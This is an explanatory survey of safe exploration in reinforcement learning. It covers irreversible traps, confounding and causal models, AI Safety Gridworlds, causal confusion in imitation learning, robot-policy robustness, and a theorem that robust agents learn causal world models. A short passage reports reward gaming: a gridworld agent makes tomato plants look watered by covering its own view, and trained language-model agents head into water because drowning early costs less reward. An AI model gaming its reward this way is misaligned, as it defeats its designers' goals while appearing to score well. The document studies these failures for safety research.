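# Causal world models and safe exploration by learning agents

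## Exploration, irreversible harm and causal models

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for what follows. The agent is not given correct answers to copy, so it must gather its own data by taking some actions whose effects it does not yet know. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping the chance or amount of serious harm within a limit during this learning, when the agent knows least. The problem is closely related to causal inference, the theory of how to work out from data what an action would bring about, because an agent that could predict the effect of an untried action would not have to take it to find out whether it is harmful.

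### Learning by trial

The basic cycle is simple, and Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) lay it out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*. At each time step the agent observes the state s of its environment and chooses an action a. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′) and returns a reward r. The rule by which the agent chooses is its policy, π, which may fix one action for each state or assign probabilities to several. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the odds of what comes next, so that the earlier history adds nothing. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

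E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A model-free agent learns which actions pay without learning to predict what they do. Q-learning, the textbook case, keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state and action: an estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves that number a little towards what has just happened,

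Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

with α a small step size and the maximum running over the actions a′ available next. An agent that falls down a staircase and receives −100 ends up with a low number for that step in that state. Its table holds nothing about stairs anywhere else.

A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts what will follow from a given action in a given state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes planning, where the agent uses the model to compare candidate action sequences before acting, from learning in imagination, where the model generates practice runs for training the policy. A policy trained in imagination may never consult the model again. The paper also notes that a model can contain enough information for the task but too little for safety. MuZero, a planning system that predicts rewards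 and values without reconstructing its observations, retains information that helps it score. It may therefore miss a difference between two situations with the same expected reward, even when that difference determines whether an action is safe.

Both sorts of agent must explore, since an agent that always repeats the best action it has found so far will miss better ones. The crudest method is to act at random occasionally. Amin and colleagues warn that in robotics this can mean choosing the same unsafe action repeatedly. More directed methods steer the agent towards places it has rarely visited, sometimes with a curiosity reward that the agent gives itself for novelty.

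### Mistakes with no way back

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route looks better per trip, at about 89 expected points (0.99 × 90) against 80. But a robot that always takes it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Baumann and colleagues use the example to argue that expected values can mislead. In this case the misleading value is the average per trip, because if the trips that a destroyed robot never makes are counted as zeros, the safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip on. A robot that already knows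 the 1% risk can calculate this, but one that has to learn the risk by trial is destroyed the first time the hazard occurs.

Destruction is a trap, a state from which the agent can never return to the states it could reach before. Most of the theory of exploration leaves traps out. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, note that the usual guarantees assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. (Other authors call such an MDP "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for something stricter.) This condition matters a great deal, though researchers often present it as a harmless technicality. If every state can be reached again, a bad action can waste no more than the time needed to get back, so an algorithm can safely favour whatever it has tried least. Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample is a robot helicopter learning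 to fly, which cannot recover on its own from a crash.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also identifies less obvious forms of the assumption. Some theorists let the agent return to its starting point at regular intervals, as in a video game. Others change the definition of regret, which usually measures how much less the agent obtains than a reference policy would have obtained. They start the reference policy from whatever state the agent has reached. An agent that has irreparably damaged itself then incurs no regret from then on, because no policy could do better from that state.

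The puzzle that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell" shows what happens without the assumption. An agent must choose between two actions, one leading to a reward of, say, 1 on every later step and the other to 0 on every later step, and it doesn't know which is which. Suppose it picks the left-hand action with probability p. Its expected regret over T steps is pT if that action leads to hell and (1 − p)T if the other one does. Whatever p is, one of these is at least T/2, so in one of the two worlds the average loss per step never falls below one half. Theorists expect a good learner to have sublinear regret, meaning that its average loss per step shrinks towards zero, but no learner can achieve this in both worlds. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) states that when traps exist, sublinear regret is impossible even for a finite class of environments without further assumptions.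 According to the paper, most methods with proven performance therefore assume either that no mistake is fatal or that many fatal mistakes in training are acceptable.

That second assumption is reasonable for a board game or a simulator, because a simulated crash does no damage. It stops being reasonable when the agent keeps learning in the world, or meets something there that the simulator lacked, and these are the situations in which one would want a guarantee. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) says that much of the field "assumes away the problem" in this sense.

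One way to account for irreversible harm is to require that the agent can probably return home. Moldovan and Abbeel call an exploring policy δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, a return policy exists that brings it home with probability at least δ. They show that the condition must apply to whole policies rather than to individual states or actions, because a safe policy may take an action rarely while an unsafe one repeats the same action until harm becomes likely. Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that no efficient method is known, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly.

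That stricter condition has the form of a constrained Markov decision process, the most common formal setting for safe reinforcement learning. Alongside the reward, each step carries a cost c, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and the agent must solve

maximise E[Σ rₜ] over policies π, subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. With known transition probabilities, linear programming solves this efficiently. Two features of the formula matter for what it can promise. The limit applies to an average: if destruction costs 1 and d is 0.01 per trip, the delivery robot may walk through the crowd every day. And the formula describes the policy that the agent should end up with, while a learner has to respect the limit before it knows the probabilities that enter into it. According to Plaut and colleagues, work that does rule out catastrophe within this formalism gives the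 agent a good deal beforehand, either the exact safety constraint or a fully safe policy together with regular resets.

### Ignorance and chance

The delivery robot's 1% comes from randomness in the environment (aleatoric uncertainty), so it stays at 1% however much the robot learns. Epistemic uncertainty is the agent's ignorance, which more data would reduce. A planner that merges the two into one probability can lead the agent into a state it cannot recover from.

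Suppose a robot considers entering a room whose door, from the inside, either always opens when pushed or never does. It gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it averages the two, it models a door that opens on half of all pushes, and predicts that it will get out within ten pushes with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. Its chance of getting out is actually 50%, however many times it pushes. Moldovan and Abbeel use a similar two-world counterexample to show that a policy that is safe in the averaged model can be unsafe under the original belief. An agent that models the two worlds separately can also see that a test from the outside, with the door propped open, would settle the question before it enters. Much of the work on safe exploration therefore depends on good estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

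### Seeing and doing

Some errors do not show up as uncertainty. An agent may learn from a large, accurate record of what others did, predict that record almost perfectly, and still be wrong about what its own actions will do.

Suppose the pressure in a tank is low 80% of the time and high 20% of the time, and human operators can read it but the agent can't. The operators open a relief valve in 50% of low-pressure cases and 5% of high-pressure cases. Opening the valve bursts a pipe in 1% of cases when the pressure is low and in 60% when it is high. These rates give the following counts over 10,000 cases.

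| | Low pressure | High pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Operators open the valve | 4,000 | 100 | 4,100 |
| Bursts in those openings | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Bursts if an agent opens it in every case | 80 | 1,200 | 1,280 |

The logs therefore show a burst in 100 of 4,100 openings, or 2.4%. An agent that opens the valve regardless of the pressure bursts the pipe in 1,280 of 10,000 cases, or 12.8%, more than five times as often. As sums over the hidden pressure:

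P(burst | open) = (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.60) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.010 / 0.41 ≈ 0.024

P(burst | do(open)) = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.128

The notation do(open) stands for an intervention, in which something opens the valve from outside, rather than an observer finding it open. The risk at each pressure is the same in both lines, but the weight on high pressure differs. High pressure accounts for only 2.4% of the operators' openings (100 of 4,100; the match with the burst rate is a coincidence) but 20% of the agent's. Pressure is a confounder here, a factor that influences both the action and its outcome, so their correlation misstates the action's effect. Opening the valve looked safe in the operators' data because they were careful to avoid doing it at high pressure.

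A structural causal model makes the difference exact. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) defines it as background variables with a probability distribution, variables inside the model, and one function for each inside variable that computes its value from some of the others and from the background. For the tank, one function sets the pressure, another computes the valve's position from the pressure and the operator's habits, and a third uses the pressure, the valve's position and the strength of the metal to determine whether the pipe bursts. An intervention replaces the valve's function with the constant "open" and leaves the other functions unchanged. The pressure therefore keeps its ordinary 80–20 split, which gives the weights in the second sum.

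Confounding can also mislead in the other direction. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a clinic whose doctors give treatment A only to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. None of the patients on A recover, because they are too old to recover on either treatment. A would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it. For one value of the example's free parameter, B cures 37.5% of its patients in the records but would cure only 30% of the whole population. An agent that learned from the records without seeing the patients' ages would wrongly rank B above A.

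More records of the same kind do not help. A million further entries from the tank would make the 2.4% figure more precise, and several models trained on them would agree closely, so an agent that measures its ignorance by disagreement between models would find very little. The problem remains even when the task is a proper MDP. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a store in which an unrecorded operating error disturbs both the manager's restocking decision and the day's profit. The records satisfy the Markov property, and in them every decision appears to earn 0.1 a day. But by the example's equations, an agent that sets the decision itself earns 0.82 a day under one rule and 0.18 under the opposite rule. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for any MDP of this general form, there is another that generates the same records but responds differently to interventions.

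### When an ordinary model is enough

The gap closes if the agent sees the full state, nothing hidden influences both the action and the outcome, and the data cover the relevant actions in the relevant states. Under these conditions, which many reinforcement learners meet, an ordinary action-conditioned world model learns the right effects. If the logs include the pressure, a model trained on them estimates the risk of opening the valve at 1% when the pressure is low and 60% when it is high, so the agent can leave the valve shut when the pressure is high. Coverage is harder to achieve than it looks, because competent people rarely take the most dangerous actions and their records therefore contain the least data about them. The 60% estimate is based on only 100 openings out of 10,000 cases, and there would have been none if the operators had been a little more careful.

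An agent that collects its own data avoids the confounding. Its policy can depend only on what it observes, so hidden factors can't influence its choices, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the condition of no unmeasured confounders then holds. This is why much of reinforcement learning has managed without an explicit theory of causes. But collecting the data can cause the damage that the agent wanted to learn how to avoid. Opening the valve blindly a thousand times would bring its estimate to within about one percentage point of the true burst rate, 12.8%, but would break about 128 pipes. Using the existing logs would break no more pipes, but the resulting estimate would be misleading.

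Causal structure partly solves this problem, since it lets an agent use mechanisms learned separately to predict the effects of combinations of interventions that nobody has tried. Suppose engineers have measured on a test rig that the pipe bursts in 60% of high-pressure cases and 1% of others, and have seen in the plant that slowing a pump cuts the share of high-pressure cases from 20% to 5%. Nobody has ever slowed the pump and opened the valve together. Slowing the pump changes the function for the pressure but not the function for the burst, so the predicted chance of a burst is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 4%. A network trained on the two interventions separately might arrive at the same figure, but its training doesn't guarantee that. The causal prediction also depends on the assumed structure being correct. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the missing arrows in a causal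 diagram represent its assumptions, and here there is no arrow from the pump directly to the burst. If the slowed pump also shakes the pipe, the burst depends on the pump directly and the 4% figure is wrong.

A correct causal model makes an agent careful only if the planner uses it and the objective penalizes harms such as a burst pipe. Wang and colleagues add that a planner searching for the best predicted outcome tends to choose actions whose results its model overestimates, so errors that are rare overall can be common among the chosen actions.

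Several practical questions remain. Does an agent with a causal model of its own effects cope better with unfamiliar hazards than an ordinary predictor with enough varied experience? One line of theory holds that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. How much does curiosity add to the risk, given that it draws an agent towards the places where its predictions are worst? Which exploration methods keep harm within a limit, and what must someone know, assume or supply beforehand for their guarantees to hold?

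## Gridworld agents that meet a hazard in a new place

In 2017, DeepMind researchers published a set of small test worlds for safety problems. Two of the worlds contain a deadly hazard, lava in one and water in the other, and two state-of-the-art learning algorithms did badly in both. A 2019 paper on imitation learning explained how a driving policy could learn to brake for the wrong reason. Both papers give early examples of agents that do well in training and then fail because they have learned too little, or the wrong thing, about the danger.

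### Lava and water

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses worlds that are grids of at most ten by ten cells, in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. Episodes last at most 100 steps.

Each world has two scoring rules. The agent sees and learns from the reward function. A hidden performance function measures what the designers want. In one world, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. The performance function counts only the plants that really have water. Leike and colleagues call a world where the two functions differ a specification problem, and one where they coincide a robustness problem. The lava and island worlds are both robustness problems, so an agent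 that dies there has done badly by the reward it was trained on, rather than exploited a gap between that reward and the hidden score.

In the lava world, the agent must cross a bridge over a lava lake to reach the goal. It trains in a single layout and is tested with the bridge moved one cell up or down at random. Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that would cope with this shift. The agent could sense the lava at each step and steer around it, or it could take the route that stayed furthest from the lava in training, so that a small shift does no harm.

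The island world tests behaviour during learning. The agent is a robot, and entering the water breaks it and ends the episode. At every step it receives its distance from the nearest water cell, and the designers want that distance to stay above zero from the first episode.

The two algorithms were Rainbow and A2C. Rainbow is an elaborate form of Q-learning in which a neural network replaces the table of values. A2C adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Both are model-free. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 in the lava test and A2C averaged −78.5. A safe crossing scores about 40. In some runs the agent headed straight into the lava, and in others it pushed against the same wall until time ran out. On the island, both agents learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than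 100 times. They ignored the distance reading because neither algorithm has a mechanism for using a constraint. DeepMind (2017) called the results "unsurprising", since nobody had designed these agents for such problems.

The training data partly explains the lava result. While the lava stays put, a rule based on the agent's own position ("from this cell, go right") gets the same reward as a rule based on where the lava is, so training doesn't favour the rule that would still work when the lava moves. The same could happen to an agent with a world model. Trained on one layout, the model might learn that moving up from a certain cell is fatal, rather than that lava is fatal, and still predict every training episode correctly. The experiment is therefore evidence about the effects of narrow experience at least as much as about the lack of a model.

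### The brake light

In imitation learning, an agent learns from records of an expert at work. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from the accompanying observation. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that such a network can act worse when given more information.

They illustrate this with a thought experiment about a car. One network receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. An identical network receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Suppose the records contain 2,000 frames, in which the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each braking and in the first frame after it, which makes 20 errors, or 99% accuracy. But a car that follows this rule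 on the road never brakes, because the light can't come on until the car brakes. The masked network has to rely on something else that predicts braking, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

The confounder here is the previous state together with the expert's previous action. When a pedestrian steps out, the driver brakes, and a moment later the light is on and the driver is still braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the same structure more simply, with the hazard on the road causing both the braking and the light. The correlation holds while the expert drives, but once the policy drives, the light depends on the policy's own braking. In the notation of interventions, P(brake | light on) is high in the records, but P(brake | do(light on)) is no higher than usual, because switching the light on by hand would not make a driver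 brake.

De Haan and colleagues ran their tests on the control tasks MountainCar and Hopper and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one version of each task, the policy could also see the previous action, as an extra number or as a digit in the corner of the screen. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same. The policies with the extra input predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly, and in Pong they were more accurate than the policies without it. But they earned less reward than those policies when they acted in the tasks themselves. Some needed many more demonstrations to catch up, and others never did.

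The paper also reprints results that Dequan Wang and others obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A driving policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). On the road, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), though the collision figures varied widely (±5.72 and ±2.55). De Haan and colleagues interpret the difference as the result of a mistaken cause, which fits the pattern in their own tests, but the original study did not make that attribution.

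### Finding the cause by intervention

On MountainCar, an algorithm could not find the true causes of the expert's actions from the records alone. The previous action has no influence on the expert, yet it carried 0.654 bits of information about the expert's next action, compared with 0.377 and 0.707 bits for the two real causes. Standard causal discovery would check whether each input still carries information once the previous state and action are known. With those known, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, because the current state follows from the previous one by fixed rules. An algorithm of this kind would therefore find no cause of the expert's action.

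De Haan and colleagues therefore intervene. They first train a single network to act on any subset of its inputs. During training a random mask G, a string of zeros and ones, switches some inputs off, and the network receives what remains along with the mask itself:

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each mask is a hypothesis about which inputs cause the expert's actions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ masks, or about a billion for the 30 numbers into which they compressed a Pong screen.

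The algorithm then runs the policy for an episode under one mask, records the total reward, and fits a linear regression that estimates how much each input contributes to the reward. It samples each later mask G with probability proportional to exp⟨w, G⟩, where w holds the regression weights, so the search concentrates on inputs that increase the reward. If an expert is available, the algorithm can ask for the right action in the states where the masked policies disagree most.

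On MountainCar and Hopper, the episode-based search found the true causes and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. GAIL, which tries to match whole demonstrated trajectories, needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, the search performed as well as policies that used the same compression but never saw the digit. Expert queries worked on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games. The method also needs inputs that represent causes and irrelevant factors separately. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation, the score after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

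The search is a form of exploration, so it carries the usual risk outside a simulator. The algorithm has to run a mask's policy to discover that the mask is wrong, and in the driving example one of those policies waits for the brake light before braking. Asking an expert does not remove the danger, because the algorithm collects its questions by running a mixture of the masked policies.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work did not accept the causal diagnosis and instead blamed feedback, in which the policy's own actions lead it into situations that the expert's records do not cover. The paper calls the problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning", whatever name it is given. In one well-known form, a driving policy sees its own speed and learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

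### Two faults and a missing comparison

Rainbow and A2C are model-free, so they have no model of what lava does. The brake-light policy does rely on a relation between its inputs and the right action, but it treats an effect of braking as the cause. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner which correctly predicts the expert's action under every intervention on the inputs must have the right causal graph. That graph describes why the expert brakes, but not what braking does to the car or the pedestrian.

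Neither experiment compares two agents that differ only in whether they have a causal model of their own effects. Leike and colleagues tested only model-free agents. De Haan and colleagues matched their policies carefully, but the policies received different observations, and none predicted the consequences of an action. Showing that causal structure helps would require a controlled comparison of forward models, such as other researchers have made with planners.

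### Moved and new hazards in 2025 and 2026

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) gave four language models the DeepMind worlds as text. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the four moves, but no rules or goal. The average scores were as follows.

| Model | Lava world (maximum about 40) | Island (maximum about 45) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −34.9 | 43.7 |
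| GPT-5-mini | −34.1 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −54.7 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −6.5 | 45.5 |

The lava failures have a different cause from those of 2017. These models had no training in a fixed layout that could mislead them, and their written reasoning shows that they interpreted the letter L as lava and tried to go around it. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini miscounted its column, placed itself below the gap, and stepped up into the lava. All four models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may do better.

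Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The trained models solved the lava task at every size. On the island, however, most of them headed for the water. They treated it as the goal, probably because both end the episode. The reward strengthened this mistake, because an agent that drowns after three steps loses about 3 points, whereas one that wanders for the full 50 steps loses 50. In one training run, the largest model learned to reach the goal, but this result did not hold across runs.

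Robots provide a more practical test. A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and many researchers evaluate such policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that policies with success rates above 90% nearly collapsed when objects changed position. The arm kept reaching for the place where the object had been in training, even when the object was gone. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports a newer policy that succeeds in 93% of cases when instructions are reworded but only 18% when objects are moved. These objects are targets, not hazards, but the fault resembles that of an agent that has memorised one lava layout.

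A learned policy can still work when objects move. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy, trained on deliberately varied data, that succeeds in 96.5% of cases after objects swap places. When its developers left the images unchanged but gave each detected object the position of another, success in the swapped layouts fell to 3%, which is good evidence that the policy uses the objects' locations.

An agent can also keep relying on a mistaken cause. In a test in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, a white background coincided with horizontal pulls. The policy followed the background and often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, making the upper book fall. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after the researchers identified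 the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

The most informative experiment on new obstacles is in *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026), which places objects in the path that the robot arm would normally take. Across three policies, collision rates rose from 9–15% of episodes in clean scenes to 32–45% in cluttered ones. The team also trained one policy, π0.5, on two sets of 8,000 demonstrations. It succeeded in 23.8% of cluttered episodes after training only on clean scenes, and in 55.4% after training only on cluttered ones. With clutter in the training data, replacing the obstacles with unfamiliar ones made little difference to success. So varied experience helps a great deal without any explicit causal model. Even so, the clutter-trained policy finished only 38.3% of cluttered episodes without hitting anything. *VLPSA* (2026) adds that training on scenes with many obstacles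 gives no hard guarantee of safety, because safety still degrades with new layouts and unfamiliar shapes.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, come closer to the missing comparison. They added obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks in which the arm had rarely met any, and π0.5 avoided collisions in fewer than one episode in five. Without changing the policy, they then put a safety layer between it and the motors. The layer finds the most dangerous obstacle, encloses it and the gripper in ellipsoids, calculates whether the next movement would make them collide, and if so changes the movement as little as possible to prevent that. They report improvements of more than 50% in obstacle avoidance and nearly 10% in task success. The same policy ran with and without a model of what its movements do, but engineers supplied that model, and the layer also includes a detector that locates the obstacle,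 so the gain does not come from the model alone. The accompanying proof covers only the gripper and assumes that the detector has found the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose both objects.

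## The proof that robust agents must learn a causal model

The robot policies trained on cluttered scenes coped better with unfamiliar obstacles, although nobody had given them a causal model. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, for a restricted class of decisions, an agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. This holds whatever the agent's architecture and training. The proof gives a procedure for extracting the model from the agent's choices.

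### The decision and the changes

A causal influence diagram represents a decision as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. Chance variables describe the environment, the decision D is the agent's action, and the utility U is a number that the agent tries to make large on average. For each chance variable V, a table P(v | pa_V) gives the probability of each value v, given the values pa_V of V's direct causes, or "parents". The agent supplies the table for D, which is its policy π(d | pa_D). The parents of D are what the agent observes before choosing.

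Take an agent that decides each evening whether to post an ice warning for a bridge. It scores 1 if it warns and ice forms, or if it stays silent and no ice forms, and 0 otherwise. With F for frost and I for ice, the diagram is F → I → U ← D. Half of all nights are frosty, and ice forms on 70% of frosty nights and 10% of the others. The agent sees neither frost nor ice before it decides. (The bridge is an illustration, but the 70% and 10% come from a worked example by Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*.)

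Richens and Everitt model a change in the environment as a local intervention, do(V = f(v)), which replaces each value v of a variable with f(v), regardless of any other variable. The simplest case fixes a variable at one value, as when a road crew clears the bridge, do(no ice). Another local intervention moves every object in a scene by the same distance. The interventions are local because using non-local ones would require knowing part of the causal structure that the proof sets out to recover. For example, an intervention that made frost depend on ice would create a loop if ice already depended on frost. A mixture of local interventions, σ = Σ pᵢσᵢ, applies σᵢ with probability pᵢ. The agent knows these probabilities but not which intervention took place.

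The theorems rest on two assumptions. The first is that the decision D does not influence any environment variable that in turn influences the utility U. Formally, Desc_D ∩ Anc_U = ∅, where Desc_D contains everything that D affects and Anc_U everything that affects U. The bridge example satisfies this assumption because posting a warning does not melt ice, and ordinary classification tasks satisfy it too. The second assumption, domain dependence, is that the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. If posting no warning were best in every possible climate, an agent could be perfectly robust without knowing anything about ice.

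### The three theorems

Let Σ be the set of all mixtures of local interventions on the environment, including those that hide some of the agent's observations. Let π_σ be the policy that the agent follows under the shift σ, and π*_σ the best policy under σ. The agent's regret is at most δ if, for every σ in Σ,

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ.

Theorem 1 covers a perfect agent (δ = 0). For almost all tasks that meet the two assumptions, the agent's policies determine the causal graph over all the variables that influence the utility, and the conditional probability table P(v | pa_V) for each of them.

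Theorem 2 allows some regret. The policies then determine an approximate model P′ with

|P′(v | pa_V) − P(v | pa_V)| ≤ γ(δ),

where γ(0) = 0 and γ grows linearly with δ as long as δ is small. The extracted graph contains no false arrows, but it may lack arrows for effects about as small as the regret.

Conversely, a correct causal model that includes all common causes is enough to calculate the best policy under any such shift, for any utility that depends on the model's variables (Theorem 3). If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most a small ε, the regret grows linearly with ε.

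The words "almost all" exclude finely tuned cases, which would have probability zero if someone drew the probabilities and utilities at random. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a variable changes the spread of the utility but not its average. An agent that maximises the average can ignore this variable, though a person worried about rare disasters would take it into account.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

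Suppose an observer knows the variables and the scoring rule for the bridge, but none of the probabilities. The observer can recover the probabilities by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes.

Start with the intervention do(frost). The agent posts a warning, since ice is then more likely than not. Now mix this intervention with one that makes silence the right choice, do(no ice). With probability q the night is frosty, and with probability 1 − q the crew clears the bridge. The expected scores are

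warning: 0.7q

silence: 0.3q + (1 − q) = 1 − 0.7q.

They are equal at q = 5/7, or about 0.71. A perfect agent stays silent below that point and warns above it. The observer, who doesn't know the 0.7, calls it p and solves pq = 1 − pq, which gives p = 1/(2q) = 0.7. To locate the switch, the procedure draws many values of q at random between 0 and 1 and counts how often the agent stays silent.

The same steps work for do(no frost). The agent stays silent in that case, so the observer mixes in do(ice), and the agent switches at q = 5/9. This gives a 90% chance of no ice, so the chance of ice is 10%. Frost therefore raises the probability of ice from 10% to 70% when nothing else differs, and the observer can draw the arrow from F to I.

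The frequency of frost is still unknown. To find it, the observer does not intervene on the weather and mixes an ordinary night with do(ice). The switch at q = 5/6 implies that ice forms on 40% of ordinary nights. If x is the share of frosty nights, then 0.7x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.4, so x = 0.5. The observer can therefore infer how often frost occurs from the agent's ice warnings, even though the agent has never forecast frost.

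In general, let Δ be the expected utility of one action minus that of the other under the shift of interest, and Δ′ the same difference under an intervention that fixes every variable. At the switch, qΔ + (1 − q)Δ′ = 0. The scoring rule alone gives Δ′, so the observer can solve for Δ and then for the unknown probability. The proof applies this step to the direct causes of the utility, then to their causes, and so on up the graph. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the intuition that, to keep control of the utility under disturbances, an agent must account for how the utility's causes affect it, how their own causes affect them, and so on.

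Allowing regret makes the switching point less certain. An agent that may lose up to 0.05 points could switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, so the observer's estimate of p would lie between 0.67 and 0.74. Doubling the permitted loss roughly doubles the error, as expected from Theorem 2. With a permitted loss of 0.4 points, the agent could stay silent in every mixture of do(frost) and do(no ice), and the observer could no longer tell from its choices whether frost matters.

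Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated imperfect agents that chose at random whenever the worse action stayed within the regret limit. With a limit of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two actions, the procedure still found the right causal structure in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. Richens and Everitt calculated these agents' policies from the true probabilities, so the test shows that the procedure tolerates errors, but not whether any trained network is robust enough for the theorem to apply.

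### What follows for hazards

By the contrapositive of Theorem 2, if a causal model accurate to within γ(δ) cannot be recovered from an agent's policies, then the agent's regret exceeds δ under at least one shift in Σ. The theorem doesn't identify that shift, and the loss may be small. For example, suppose the bridge agent acts as if ice formed on 60% of frosty nights. In the first mixture, it switches at q = 5/6 instead of 5/7. It chooses wrongly only between those two values, where it loses at most a sixth of a point on average.

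Low regret also doesn't guarantee safety. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, an agent with a regret of 0.01 can still have a 1% chance of producing the worst outcome when the best was available. The model also covers only what influences the utility. If the agent's score doesn't depend on the stream below the bridge, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will learn that de-icing salt kills fish.

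Σ is also very large, since it contains every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable. No agent in the previous section came close to handling all of them. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts has learned some causal relations but not the whole model. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the robot policies trained on clutter contain a causal model.

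The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt compare it to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients, and has to work out how it changes the meaning of their symptoms. This assumption doesn't weaken the necessity result, because an agent that copes without the information could also cope with it by ignoring it. But it matters for Theorem 3, because an agent with a perfect causal model of a lava field may still walk into lava if it hasn't noticed that the lava moved. To address this, *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) has the agent maintain probabilities over both the possible shifts and the states of the world, and update them as it observes. The paper proves that the value of a plan keeps the mathematical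 form that a standard family of planning algorithms relies on. The agent still needs to start with a list of possible shifts.

The result also limits what training data can achieve. Suppose a network learns to diagnose a disease from a symptom. If the disease causes the symptom, a drug that suppresses the symptom leaves the disease in place. If the symptom causes the disease, the drug may prevent it. Data on how often the two occur together fit both possibilities, so without further assumptions no learning algorithm can guarantee the right response in both cases. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new conditions involves a causal discovery problem. They add that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but the agent can't learn one that its data do not determine.

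### Actions that change the world

The first assumption excludes the cases that matter most for safe exploration. In the lava world, the agent's action changes its position, and its position determines whether it survives. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that their theorems don't cover Markov decision processes. They expect the theorems can be extended, since they think the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs. Ceriscioli (2026) takes the restriction more seriously, writing in *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* that it confines the results to "a very limited set of decision tasks".

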